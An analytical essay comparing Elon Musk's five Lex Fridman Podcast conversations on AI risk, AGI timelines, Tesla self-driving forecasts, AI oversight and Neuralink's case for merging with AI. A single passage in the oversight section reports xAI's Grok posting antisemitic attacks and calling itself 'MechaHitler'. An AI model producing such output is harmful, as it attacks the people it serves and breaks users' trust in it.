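# Elon Musk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, 2019 to 2024: AI risk, AGI forecasts, Neuralink and truth-seeking AI

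## The five conversations and how they came about

The *Lex Fridman Podcast*, called the *Artificial Intelligence Podcast* in 2019, is a series of long interviews about science, technology, history and philosophy. Its host, Lex Fridman, was studying driver-assistance systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when he first interviewed Elon Musk that year. In 2025 he still introduced himself in the podcast's listing as an AI researcher "at MIT and beyond". Musk, the chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was a guest five times between April 2019 and August 2024 and appears not to have returned. By the fifth conversation he also ran xAI, an AI laboratory building the kind of system he had warned about in the second.

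Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Digital superintelligence is Musk's usual term for more advanced AI that out-thinks people in every way. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or the permanent ruin of civilization.

Neither man keeps strictly to these meanings. In the 2024 episode, *Elon Musk: Neuralink and the Future of Humanity*, Fridman asked whether xAI might be the one to build AGI. When Musk asked what he meant by AGI, Fridman said a system smarter than the whole human species. Musk replied that people would generally call that artificial superintelligence. He put one threshold at AI smarter than any single person and a far higher one at AI smarter than eight billion people with computers. A remark that AGI is near can therefore mean quite different things, depending on whose definition is used.

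### April 2019: a study of Tesla drivers

Musk first appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast in *Elon Musk: Tesla Autopilot*, a 33-minute episode released on 12 April 2019. The interview grew out of a paper that Fridman's group at MIT had just released on drivers using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The paper studied what the group called functional vigilance, meaning whether drivers stay alert enough to take over in time. Musk posted a line from the abstract on Twitter, and Tesla's staff offered Fridman an interview.

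The group had been filming drivers' faces and bodies since soon after Autopilot's public release, more than three years earlier. From the recordings, the researchers identified about 18,900 disengagements, when a driver takes control back from the software, and judged whether each driver was watching the road and able to take over in time. Fridman told Musk that the drivers in the data were staying vigilant. Earlier research on people who supervise automation would instead lead one to expect a "vigilance decrement", a decline in attention as the machine does more of the work.

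Fridman himself raised the main criticism he had heard, which was that his drivers were a small subset of all Tesla drivers, and that a small minority whose attention slips could account for much of the danger. The objection is serious because an average over thousands of good takeovers can hide a few very bad drivers. As Fridman described it, the study also counted disengagements, so a driver who should have taken over but never did left nothing to annotate. The data are therefore better evidence that drivers who took over were ready to do so than that drivers in general stay alert.

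Musk answered that the question would soon be moot, without defending the sample. He said the software was improving so fast that a human supervisor would add nothing to safety and might reduce it. He compared such supervisors to the operators who once moved elevators between floors with a lever, and said nobody would now feel safer with a stranger at that lever.

The same reasoning explains the one disagreement that Fridman singled out in his introduction. Fridman works on cameras that estimate a driver's gaze, posture and mental load, and he believed such monitoring would help in both the short and the long term. Musk agreed that it makes sense when the driving system is no more reliable than a person, but saw little use for it once the system is dramatically better. They disagreed more about timing than principle, since Musk expected the system to reach that point within a year or two.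 His reasoning still supported using the cameras until then. When Fridman asked about driver monitoring again that November, Musk pointed to the sensor that detects the driver's hands through torque on the steering wheel.

Fridman opened the episode by stating his independence. He said he had accepted Tesla's offer with full control over the questions and over what to release, and had cut nothing of substance. He had never spoken to Musk before, had never received research funding from Tesla, and had never owned a Tesla or its stock. The statement covers money and editorial control well, but it cannot remove the concern about selection, since Tesla offered its chief executive to a researcher whose findings suited the company. That does not make the findings wrong, but it probably helps explain why the interview took place.

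Musk then ran Tesla, SpaceX and Neuralink, a company developing brain implants. Tesla had recently replaced a system from the chipmaker Nvidia with a self-driving computer of its own design. Musk said the new computer could process about ten times as much and held two complete systems, either of which could run the car if the other failed. Fridman asked mostly about this kind of engineering. He asked how Tesla found rare, difficult situations in the data from its roughly 400,000 camera-equipped cars, and why Autopilot would switch on almost anywhere with visible lanes when Cadillac confined its rival system to mapped highways. General AI came up only in the last few minutes. Fridman closed by asking what one question Musk would ask an AGI, and Musk answered, "What's outside the simulation?"

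### November 2019: inside Neuralink

*Elon Musk: Neuralink, AI, Autopilot, and the Pale Blue Dot* followed seven months later and, at 36 minutes, was only slightly longer than the first conversation. Fridman's remarks about the work "being done here" suggest that they spoke at Neuralink's offices. He listed Musk's companies as Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and the Boring Company, which digs tunnels. Neuralink had not yet put a device in a person, but it had developed flexible wires thin enough to thread into brain tissue and a robot to sew them in.

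Fridman started with consciousness and then turned to what he called a darker topic, the existential threat of AI. He offered Musk three possible solutions, which were more technical or political work on AI safety, settling other planets, and merging with AI. Musk took up the political side of AI safety and argued for a government agency to oversee AI. Fridman then steered him to merging with AI, and most of the remaining AI discussion concerned the brain and brain implants. AI as a danger to humanity, and Neuralink as a partial answer, are more central to this episode than to the other four, in good part because of the options Fridman offered.

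The rest of the conversation was lighter, covering Tesla's driverless parking feature and karaoke in the car. At the end, Musk read aloud Carl Sagan's passage on the Earth as a pale blue dot. He stopped at the line that there is nowhere else our species could migrate, and objected that this was false because of Mars.

### December 2021: rockets, Mars and money

The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk: SpaceX, Mars, Tesla Autopilot, Self-Driving, Robotics, and AI* followed on 28 December 2021. It runs about two and a half hours and, judging by Fridman's asides, was recorded in Austin, Texas. Musk still had the same four companies. Fridman began with SpaceX's first flight carrying astronauts to orbit, in May 2020. They then discussed the Raptor rocket engine, the cost of moving a ton of cargo to Mars, how a Martian colony should make its laws, and money, which Musk described as a database for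 allocating resources. After a long discussion of self-driving, they talked about Tesla's planned humanoid robot and the history of the world wars, and Musk rated memes.

Despite the "AI" in the title, the conversation contains no real discussion of AI as a catastrophic risk and none of Neuralink, even though Shivon Zilis, a Neuralink executive, was in the room. The AI they discussed was the kind that recognizes a pedestrian behind a truck. Neither man mentioned AI when they talked about how civilization might end. Fridman named nuclear weapons and pandemics, and Musk named a third world war and demographic collapse. Musk also cited Stephen Hawking's estimate of a 1% chance per century of a civilization-ending event.

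They came closest to discussing superintelligence in a joke about the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. Fridman asked for Musk's favorite idea from the show, and Musk chose a robot whose only purpose is to pass the butter. He said nobody should want a super-genius toaster, because it would hate its life. Near the end of the episode, he called it "a fundamentally good thing" to expand consciousness, including "silicon consciousness." From this episode alone, a listener would think Musk was enthusiastic about thinking machines.

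### 2023 and 2024: the owner of an AI company

*Elon Musk: War, AI, Aliens, Politics, Physics, Video Games, and Humanity* came out on 9 November 2023 and runs about two and a quarter hours. Musk had since bought Twitter, renamed it X and founded xAI. The episode's page credits him as chief executive of six companies. xAI had just released its first chatbot, Grok, which according to Musk was trained on 8,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

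Fridman took more than half an hour to reach AI. He first asked whether war is part of human nature, then turned to Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan. He mentioned that he had asked Grok, Musk's own product, whether his opening question was a good one, and that Grok had said it was. His AI questions were of a new kind. He asked whether Grok might one day discover new physics, how to keep the competition with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from turning into a race, and whether companies should publish their models for anyone to use. Between these he asked about aliens, God, the video game *Diablo 4*, X's recommendation system and the coming presidential election.

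The last conversation, of 2 August 2024, runs eight hours and 46 minutes, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk* listing on the audiobook service Mofibo. Fridman called it the longest he had done. Musk speaks only in roughly the first hour and a half. The rest features three senior people at Neuralink and Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive its implant. The episode page lists Musk as chief executive of Neuralink, SpaceX, Tesla and xAI, and as chief technology officer of X.

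Neuralink had recently operated on a second patient, in whom about 400 electrodes were picking up signals, and Musk hoped to reach ten patients in total by the end of the year. In Memphis, xAI had recently begun training on a cluster of 100,000 processors, though power fluctuations were still causing trouble. Fridman asked about both developments, how to build AGI without hurting humanity, Musk's endorsement of Donald Trump, and what might keep the United States from collapsing.

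### Comparing the episodes

The table sets the episodes against four themes.

| Episode | AI risk | AGI forecasts | Neuralink | Truth-seeking AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #18, April 2019 | A passing remark | Coming "very quickly"; no date | In the introduction only | No |
| #49, November 2019 | Central | AI will out-think people; no date | Main subject | No |
| #252, December 2021 | No | No | No | No |
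| #400, November 2023 | Yes, chiefly oversight | Signs and tests of AGI | No chapter on it | Yes |
| #438, August 2024 | Yes | Possible rivals and thresholds; no date | Main subject | Yes, as a route to safety |

Differences between the entries in a column don't necessarily show that Musk changed his mind, because Fridman chose most of the subjects and the episodes vary greatly in length. The two from 2019 together last 69 minutes, less than Musk's part of the 2024 episode.

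Musk's comments on the "great filter" show how much his answers can depend on Fridman's questions. A great filter is a hurdle that most civilizations fail to clear, which would explain why we see no aliens. Musk used the idea in 2021, 2023 and 2024 to argue for settling Mars. In 2021 and 2023 the hurdle he named was the failure to spread beyond one planet. When he made the argument again in 2024, Fridman suggested that AGI might be another filter, and Musk immediately agreed that digital superintelligence was possibly one. He might well have said the same in 2021 if Fridman had asked. The difference between the two conversations is therefore only weak evidence that Musk had stopped worrying about AI by 2021 and started again by 2024.

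Fridman's relationship with Musk also changed. In April 2019 he had never spoken to Musk, but by November 2023 he was thanking him for his "friendship over the years", and he toured the Memphis site before the 2024 interview. He still raised objections. In 2023 he told Musk that Grok, when asked for criticism, had listed Musk's missed predictions for each company, and in 2024 he warned that "truth is not an easy thing" and that people build in bias in every direction. However, he seldom pressed such points for long. Even in 2019 he spelled out his case for driver monitoring in the introduction and put it to Musk mainly as a question. He mostly did not cross-examine Musk in a way that might have forced him to make his claims more exact.

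The text of the first three episodes comes from *Lexicap*, a collection of captions produced by the speech-recognition program Whisper. The captions don't name the speakers, and they lose short replies. In the first interview, Fridman asks whether a neural network can be defended against images doctored to fool it, and then asks about "the confidence behind that answer", but the answer is missing. The human-made transcripts of 2023 and 2024 are better, though the 2023 one has "great vultures" where Musk must have said "great filters". A one-word yes or no from 2019 or 2021 is worth checking against the recording.

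## How soon AGI would come, how dangerous it would be and who should oversee it

Musk gave no date for AGI in any of his five conversations on the Lex Fridman Podcast. In April 2019 he said that "a few key ideas" were still missing but that AGI would be "upon us very quickly". He did not say what the ideas were. That November he said that AI would "unequivocally" come to out-think people in every way. Nobody can show such undated forecasts to be wrong in any particular year. The dates he has given elsewhere, and his much longer record of dated forecasts about self-driving cars, are easier to check.

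### AGI and the test of new physics

Musk's view of the route to AGI changed. In April 2019 he was amazed that people confused general intelligence with the narrow AI that finds lane lines for a car, and he likened the two to a computer and a toaster. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* of November 2023, he said that Tesla's driving software and large language models were "both headed towards AGI". By then Tesla had begun training its driving network end to end, from video to steering commands, and Musk said it had learned to read signs without being taught to read. That gave him some reason to change his mind, though he also has a commercial interest in this view because he sells the cars.

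In 2023 he was more specific about what language models lacked. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and he said small errors add up until the result makes no sense. He thought a model would have to revise its answer as a whole, as an author revises a book. This was a good guess, since the "reasoning" models that OpenAI began releasing in September 2024 work through a problem at length, and often correct themselves, before they answer.

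Fridman also asked whether AI might one day unify general relativity and quantum mechanics. Musk answered that an AI which cannot figure out new physics is "clearly not equal to humans", because humans have done it. An AI could meet this requirement and still fall short of people in other ways. The requirement is also ambiguous, since hardly any individual has discovered new physics. It suits a comparison with humanity as a whole, or with its best physicists, better than a comparison with an ordinary person.

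On a loose reading, AI has passed Musk's test of discovering new physics. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, which Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues published in February 2026, gives a formula for how gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, interact in a case where physicists had generally assumed the answer was zero. The physicists worked out the simplest cases by hand, then OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proposed the general formula and another OpenAI model proved it. But the formula follows from a decades-old theory. Musk seems to have meant more than a new consequence of known rules, because he described physics as finding the rules of the universe and engineering as using them. When he launched xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, he conceded that it had not yet discovered new physics. He thought Grok might do so in 2026 and almost certainly would within two years,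 or by mid-2027.

Musk has also forecast dates for AGI outside the podcast. In March 2024 he wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. He described the same two thresholds in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* of August 2024. At Davos in January 2026 he said he expected AI to pass the first by the end of 2026 or in 2027, and the second in 2030 or 2031. In less than two years, both forecasts had slipped by one or two years.

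### Self-driving as a check on his forecasts

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's driver-assistance software. Musk's forecasts about it are a good test of how well he predicts AI progress, because he has inside knowledge of the software and most of the dates he gave have passed.

In April 2019, Musk expected that Tesla would need to detect the driver's hands on the wheel for at least another six months. He predicted that by 2020 at the latest, human intervention would make the car less safe, and said he would be "shocked" if it didn't. He thought Tesla had already beaten its competitors, calling it "game, set, match". In November 2019, he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the main things left to solve were complex traffic lights and very winding roads.

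At the end of 2020 Tesla still required drivers to supervise the software. In May 2021 it began using the camera inside the car to detect inattentive drivers. Fridman had recommended this kind of monitoring, but Musk had expected it to be of little use by then.

Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2021 that he had expected self-driving to be very hard, but that it was "way harder than even that". He said the hard part was turning a stream of images into what he called vector space, a model of the objects around the car with their positions and movements. The software must also keep track of what it can no longer see, such as children hidden behind a truck who were about to cross in front of it. Once the model is accurate, controlling the car is more like controlling one in a video game. He had said much the same in November 2019, so he had already identified the right difficulty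 but badly underestimated it.

Fridman then asked when Tesla would reach Level 4, at which a car drives itself within set conditions and needs no human ready to take over. Musk thought it "quite likely" that Tesla would do so in 2022, but it did not. He based this forecast on a steady fall in how often drivers had to intervene. That trend is weak evidence for when Tesla would reach Level 4, because the remaining failures are rare and the trend does not show how long they will take to remove. Musk also wanted the system to be two or three times as safe as a person before drivers could stop watching.

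By November 2023 Musk acknowledged that his forecasts were generally too optimistic, but he did not correct for it. He said he had been "far too optimistic about autopilot" and was "pathologically optimistic on schedule", but added that he was only sometimes late. About a quarter of an hour later he said that Tesla's cars would be able to drive better than a human "even with hardware three", the computer that Tesla had been fitting since 2019. Asked when Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would be able to thread a needle, he said maybe a year, and reminded Fridman that he was optimistic about time.

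Musk's promise about Tesla's hardware-three chip now looks doubtful for a reason that "sometimes late" does not cover. In 2019 he said that the cars Tesla was then building had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves and that a buyer was getting "an appreciating asset". At Tesla's shareholder meeting in December 2026, he said that a bug in the chip cuts its memory bandwidth to an eighth of its successor's, when Tesla had planned on about a third. The chip is in roughly four million cars, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, a news page that summarizes a report by the website Electrek. The bug does not prove that those cars can never drive themselves.

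Tesla now runs a driverless taxi service. Progress was slow, but by August 2026 its Austin fleet appeared to be operating without supervision, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). Tesla's count of unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026).

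On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed ten million "autonomous" miles. Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not make clear whether the total includes supervised driving, so it may not be comparable with the September figure. The Cybercab, Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, was running only in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla planned to add Miami on 10 December. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, had passed 200 million miles.

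In 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have to show its advantage in crashes per mile, since deaths are too rare to give a reliable statistic. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so ordinary human drivers would most likely cover ten million miles without one. A clean record over that distance would therefore provide almost no evidence about the rate of fatal accidents. Waymo has driven enough miles to start providing such evidence.

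In 2021 Musk said that cameras and neural networks were "the only way" to solve full self-driving, because the road system is built for eyes and brains. Waymo, which has the lead, did it with laser sensors, radar and detailed maps as well as cameras, so he was wrong that nothing else would work. Tesla's service suggests that cameras can be enough, at least in some cities.

On a generous reading, Tesla reached Level 4 in a few places about four years after the date Musk gave in 2021. He has not become more cautious. Ehsan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* that in December 2026 Musk was "99% confident" that unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth in 2027. Minutes later, when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab, he was much more guarded. Tesla had said in October that customers might receive the car by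 the end of the year, and Dow (2026) objected in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that they would not be able to use it. In 2019, 2021 and 2026, Musk sounded sure that the goal was a year or two away, so a listener can learn very little from his stated confidence.

His forecasts about hardware and supply have been more accurate. In 2021 he expected a decent prototype of Optimus towards the end of 2022, and Tesla showed one walking in September 2022. In August 2024 he hoped to release Grok 3 by the end of the year "if we're lucky", and xAI released it in February 2025.

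The most impressive forecast, from November 2023, was about electricity. Musk said that within about a year the main shortage would be of voltage transformers rather than AI chips. These transformers step power down from the 300,000 volts of a transmission line towards the roughly 0.7 volts a chip needs. He expected general electricity shortages about a year after that. He argued that the makers of such equipment were not used to rapid growth, and that AI was adding to a larger rise in demand from electric cars and heating.

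The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that the US supply of power transformers would fall about 30% short of demand that year. That autumn, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's problem had shifted from a lack of chips to a lack of powered buildings to plug them into. Transformers were already scarce when Musk spoke, so he deserves only part of the credit for predicting that shortage. His prediction of an electricity shortage came true for data centers almost on schedule, but there has been no general shortage.

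Musk's AGI forecasts may slip less than his self-driving forecasts did, so adding six years to everything he says about AI would be too simple. A driverless car has to be reliable nearly all the time, while an AI can out-think people on many subjects and still make mistakes that nobody would accept in a car. But his AGI dates have so far moved about a year later with each year that passed, as his self-driving dates did. It seems sensible to treat the years he names as the earliest plausible ones.

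### How dangerous he thinks it is

In November 2019 Musk called the arrival of digital superintelligence a singularity, meaning a point after which events are very hard to predict. He said there was some probability that it would go badly and some that it would go well, but gave no numbers, and he said people should try to improve the odds.

The five episodes contain only one estimate of the chance that civilization will end, the 1% per century that Musk took from Stephen Hawking in 2021. It covers all causes, and Musk offered it "for argument's sake" while making the case for Mars as life insurance. Hawking's best-known remark on the subject, from around the time of his 2016 BBC Reith Lectures, was more pessimistic. He thought a disaster on Earth was a near certainty within the next thousand or ten thousand years. At 1% per century, the chance would be only about 10% over a thousand years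 and 63% over ten thousand.

Musk's later estimates for AI alone are far higher. In March 2024 he said he probably agreed with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. On Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025 he put the chance of annihilation at 20%. If most of that risk falls within this century, these estimates are ten to twenty times the figure he accepted in 2021 for all dangers combined.

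Musk may have become more worried as the models improved, but it is at least as likely that he calculated neither number. He used the first in an argument about Mars that would hold for any risk above zero, and the second was a round figure he took from someone else. The numbers support only the conclusion that he takes the danger seriously and still expects things to go well.

### Who should oversee it

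In November 2019, Fridman put to Musk three possible responses to the danger, and Musk took up policy first. He said that plenty of money was going into AI but too little into AI safety. He wanted a government agency to confirm that AI does not endanger the public, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the regulator of car safety. The FDA and FAA have strong powers, since a company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, or a new airliner until the FAA certifies it.

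He then said he doubted that such an agency would come in time, because a rule usually follows years after something terrible happens and the public is outraged. The car industry, he said, fought seat belts "tooth and nail" although people had known for a decade or more that belts would save many lives. He also cited the tobacco companies and the danger of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. The argument is stronger for AI than for cars, though Musk did not spell this out, because regulators could learn from deaths on the road but not from an AI disaster that killed everyone.

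Two years later, in 2021, Musk complained about too many rules. He said that laws, unlike people, don't die, so they pile up until a society can hardly do anything. Wars used to clear them away, he said, and a peaceful society needs another form of "garbage collection", the programming term for automatically freeing memory that a program no longer needs. For Mars, he suggested that every law should expire unless people vote to keep it, and that passing a law might take 60% of the vote but removing one only 40%. An AI safety agency set up on those terms would be fragile, because it would need the lasting support of more than 60% of voters, and a long period without accidents would make it look unnecessary even if its work had prevented them.

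By November 2023 Musk was proposing a weaker form of AI oversight. He asked for an objective third party, "like a referee", that could go into the leading companies, understand what they were doing, and at least voice concerns publicly, even if it had no enforcement power. He gave the example of Hinton, who had left Google and spoken out about the risks, and asked who would raise the alarm now that Hinton was no longer inside the company.

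Musk had also used the word "referee" in 2019, but for an agency like the FDA. His own seat belt example shows the limits of a referee that can only speak out. By his account, the benefits of seat belts were well known, but no one could make the carmakers install them. Such a referee helps when only the company knows about a danger, but much less when everyone knows and the companies would rather carry on. Musk did offer this as a minimum, and he did not say that he would oppose stronger powers.

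Almost immediately afterward, Musk mocked the rules on rocket launches. The FAA had approved the next flight of SpaceX's Starship, he said, but the company was still waiting for the Fish and Wildlife Service. Officials had wanted to know how likely a rocket was to hit a shark, and one part of the service would not give another part its shark data in case shark-fin hunters got hold of it. For launches from California, he said, SpaceX twice had to strap a seal to a board and play it sonic booms through headphones, using a different seal each time.

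These stories are consistent with his case for regulating AI, since one can want strict rules for large dangers and few for tiny ones. In 2019 he justified regulators by "a potential danger to the public", and a rocket landing on a shark poses little danger to the public. He was also complaining about a different agency from the FAA, which was one of his models for AI regulation.

The difficulty is who should decide which dangers are tiny. Musk was sure that the chance of hitting a shark was practically zero, and he was probably right, but he also wanted the launch to go ahead. An AI company could claim with equal confidence, and much less evidence, that its next model poses practically no risk. In April 2019 Musk had complained, as the head of a regulated company, that regulators pay too much attention to whatever gets into the press, such as the few deaths in Teslas among almost 40,000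 road deaths a year in the United States.

His record on AI laws mostly fits the distinction between large and small dangers. In August 2024, a few weeks after the last episode, he wrote on X that it was a tough call but California should probably pass SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut those models down. The bill would have applied to xAI, and OpenAI opposed it, so his support is better evidence of conviction than anything he told Fridman. The governor vetoed it.

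In July 2025 xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but rejected the rest as harmful to innovation. That December it sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Musk and his company have accepted rules about catastrophic risk but resisted rules about copyright and disclosure. Resisting disclosure is a problem for this position, because a referee who can only voice concerns needs companies to disclose information.

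His conduct as a competitor is harder to reconcile with his warnings. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and that same month he incorporated xAI. In August 2024 he told Fridman that winning in AI requires computing power that grows faster than everyone else's. In July 2025 Grok posted attacks on Jews and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI launched Grok 4 the same week. Fortune (2025) concluded that Musk had put speed before safety in his eagerness to overtake OpenAI.

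He also told Fridman in 2024 that if xAI built AGI first, its rivals would be at most about a year behind. If so, one careful lab could not keep the world safe for long, and the case for an outside regulator with real powers would be stronger than it was in 2019. Yet when Fridman asked how to build AGI without hurting humanity, Musk talked about what the AI should value and did not mention a regulator.

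## Neuralink and the argument for merging with AI

In November 2019, besides a regulator, Musk suggested that people might address the danger of AI by merging with it, which he hopes Neuralink will make possible. He argued for merging again in August 2024, on partly different grounds. By then Neuralink had operated on two people, so there were results to compare with his argument.

### How the implant works

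A brain-computer interface links the brain to a computer by reading brain signals, and may also stimulate the brain. Neuralink's N1 implant, which is about as wide as a US quarter and nine millimeters thick, plugs a hole in the skull. It has 64 flexible threads, each with 16 electrodes. DJ Seo, Neuralink's president, described the operation in the 2024 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. A surgeon opens the skull, and a robot then inserts the threads, which are too fine and floppy for a surgeon to place. The robot hooks each thread by a tiny loop and pushes it a few millimeters into the area of the motor cortex that controls the hand, avoiding blood vessels. In the first patient, the robot took about half an hour.

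The 1,024 electrodes produce about 200 megabits of data per second. The implant must not warm the surrounding tissue by two degrees Celsius or more, which limits its power use. A chip inside it therefore detects spikes, the brief electrical pulses of firing neurons, and sends only those by Bluetooth to a computer or phone. Software on that device estimates which way the user means to move a cursor. The software learns to do this from sessions in which the user attempts known movements.

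### The 2019 argument

Musk argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people should join digital superintelligence because it will be smarter than them in every way. The automatic caption then reads "at least we won't have that option", but he almost certainly said "want to have", which would mean he was arguing for keeping the choice open.

To explain why a superintelligence would tolerate such a slow partner, Musk said that each of us already contains a similar arrangement. The limbic system, which he called a "monkey brain", supplies hunger, anger and lust, and the far more intelligent cortex works to keep it happy. He said the dumb part controls the smart part, the reverse of what one would expect. Yet people like having both, and he had met nobody who wanted to delete either. He suggested that digital superintelligence could be a "tertiary layer" that coexists peacefully with the other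 two, although most of a person's intelligence would then be digital.

Musk wanted the interface before the singularity, "or at least not long after it", because he expected things to become very unstable at that point. He wanted many people to have it, so that many humans would determine the future. This was one reason for the robot, since neurosurgeons working by hand could never treat enough people.

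Asked whether Neuralink could let people merge with AI, Musk put the chance "above zero percent". Borrowing a joke from the film *Dumb and Dumber*, he said it had perhaps been one in a million and might improve to one in a thousand, then one in a hundred, then one in ten, depending on how fast Neuralink progressed. The chance that people could merge with AI and that doing so would also keep them safe must be lower, and he gave no figure for it.

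### The 2024 argument

By August 2024, Musk described Neuralink as "an idea that may help with AI safety" but said he would not call it a panacea. His main concern was now the speed of communication. He said an AI that can send terabits per second would get bored talking to a person, because it would be like talking to a tree. He asked Fridman to imagine wanting to make a plant happy when the plant says very little. If people could put out information much faster, he argued, their collective will could be better aligned with AI.

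In 2019 Musk described the tertiary layer as a future superintelligence, but in 2024 he said it was the phones and laptops people own, which already made them cyborgs. He suggested that humans might remain useful as a "source of will". The limbic system would produce desires, the cortex would plan how to satisfy them, and the computers would help.

To support the point about speed, he said that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens in a day, so a person's average output is below one bit per second. This treats a token as one bit, but a token holds more. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts English at about one bit per character, because its letters are so predictable, and counts five characters to a word. A token is roughly three quarters of a word, so it carries nearly four bits. Someone could communicate well under 86,400 tokens a day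 and still average more than one bit per second.

His conclusion is still about right. On those figures, one bit per second for a whole day comes to 86,400 characters, or 17,280 words. The psychologist Matthias Mehl and colleagues reported in 2007 that the students they recorded spoke about 16,000 words a day, or 0.93 bits per second.

But the daily average is a poor measure of how fast people can communicate. At 160 words per minute, a comfortable pace for a talk, a person would speak 17,280 words in 108 minutes, at a rate of about 13 bits per second. The average is low because people spend most of the day asleep, listening or busy with something else, and a faster link would not give them more to say.

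Musk expected the implant to reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and maybe a megabit per second in five years. He thought human output could rise by three to six orders of magnitude. He also agreed with Fridman that hundreds of millions of people would have a Neuralink within a couple of decades.

In 2019 Musk wanted humans to merge with AI before the singularity or soon after, but his own dates don't fit this well. In 2024 he told Fridman that a "futuristic cyborg" was perhaps 10 or 15 years away, which means 2034 to 2039. Even his later, slower forecast had AI becoming smarter than all humans combined in 2030 or 2031, so the merger would probably come several years after superintelligence.

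### Would a faster link give people control?

A faster link would let people tell an AI more, but the AI would still have to act on what they said. An employee who can send the chief executive a thousand emails a day does not run the company. Musk's story about the plant starts with someone who already wants to make the plant happy, and he twice said that he was describing a "benign" scenario. A faster link could help an AI that cares what people want but cannot tell what that is, but it would not help with an AI that knows and doesn't care, which is the case that makes superintelligence an existential risk. That case needs another safeguard, such as the truth-seeking AI that Musk proposes elsewhere.

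Even with a benign AI, slow human output may not be the main obstacle. Someone supervising an AI has to take in information to understand what it is doing, whereas Musk stressed the information people send out. "Collective human will" is a further difficulty because people want incompatible things. Even if everyone could state their wishes a thousand times faster, they would still need elections or some other way to settle their disagreements.

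A two-way link could also give the AI some control over the person. The N1's electrodes can stimulate neurons as well as record them, although Neuralink disabled stimulation in the hardware for its first trial. In 2024 Musk said that triggering the right neurons could make a person smell something or see things glow. Stimulation has a good medical use, because Neuralink's planned implant for blind people depends on it. But if the worry is that a superintelligence might manipulate people, connecting it to their brains seems a poor way to protect them.

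Musk's 2019 and 2024 arguments are hard to reconcile, because his comparison with the brain undercuts his point about speed. By his account, the limbic system does not understand what the cortex is doing and sends it only crude impulses, yet it remains in charge. If that is true, a simple system can control a far more intelligent one over a very slow link, and people would not need a fast link to control AI. If slow communication does weaken control, the limbic system is a poor precedent.

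The comparison is also biologically doubtful. It resembles the neuroscientist Paul MacLean's "triune brain", in which evolution added newer layers on top of a reptilian core. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen argued in 2020 that brains did not evolve this way and that researchers on brain evolution had long rejected the idea. The cortex also does not always follow the limbic system. Later in the 2024 conversation, Musk described his own habit of deleting more parts from a design than feels safe as "a cortical override to a limbic instinct".

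But suppose the cortex does serve the limbic system. That would make sense, because the two evolved in the same body and die together. Natural selection tended to remove animals whose planning did not keep them fed and help them breed. An AI has no such history with its user. A company trains it, it can run in thousands of copies, and it keeps working if the user dies. Musk's own example of today's tertiary layer, the computing power behind the dating app Tinder, serves the user's desires but also Tinder's revenue. The limbic system and cortex show that unequal partners can cooperate when their interests coincide, but it is uncertain whether an AI's interests would coincide with its user's.

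### Is the limit in the channel or in the brain?

Musk argues for speed on the assumption that people have much more to express than they can say or type. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, call this belief "the Musk illusion". They surveyed nearly a century of measurements and found that people take in information, think and act at about 10 bits per second, even though their senses gather about a billion. They counted only differences that matter to the task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard.

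Zheng and Meister use blindfolded speedcubing to test whether muscles are the bottleneck, in which case people should be much faster when they don't have to move. A competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. A cube has about 2 to the power of 65 arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second for perception alone. Competitors also tend to spend about as long looking as turning, which would be a strange coincidence if their hands were the bottleneck. In another contest, a champion memorized the order of a shuffled deck of cards at nearly 18 bits per second.

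The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. Zheng and Meister's own table lists 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech in a study of 17 languages. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the survey leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", he said, but he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Only the conscious figure matters for Musk's purpose, because people don't express their will through these unconscious signals.

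A more promising reply for Musk is that all these people were using ordinary bodies, so the measurements cannot rule out a faster stream of thought that the body never expresses. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, a paper on how brain interfaces scale, leaves open how large any such stream is but still expects diminishing returns. More electrodes can reduce errors and save the user some effort, but they may do little to help the user form the next intention faster.

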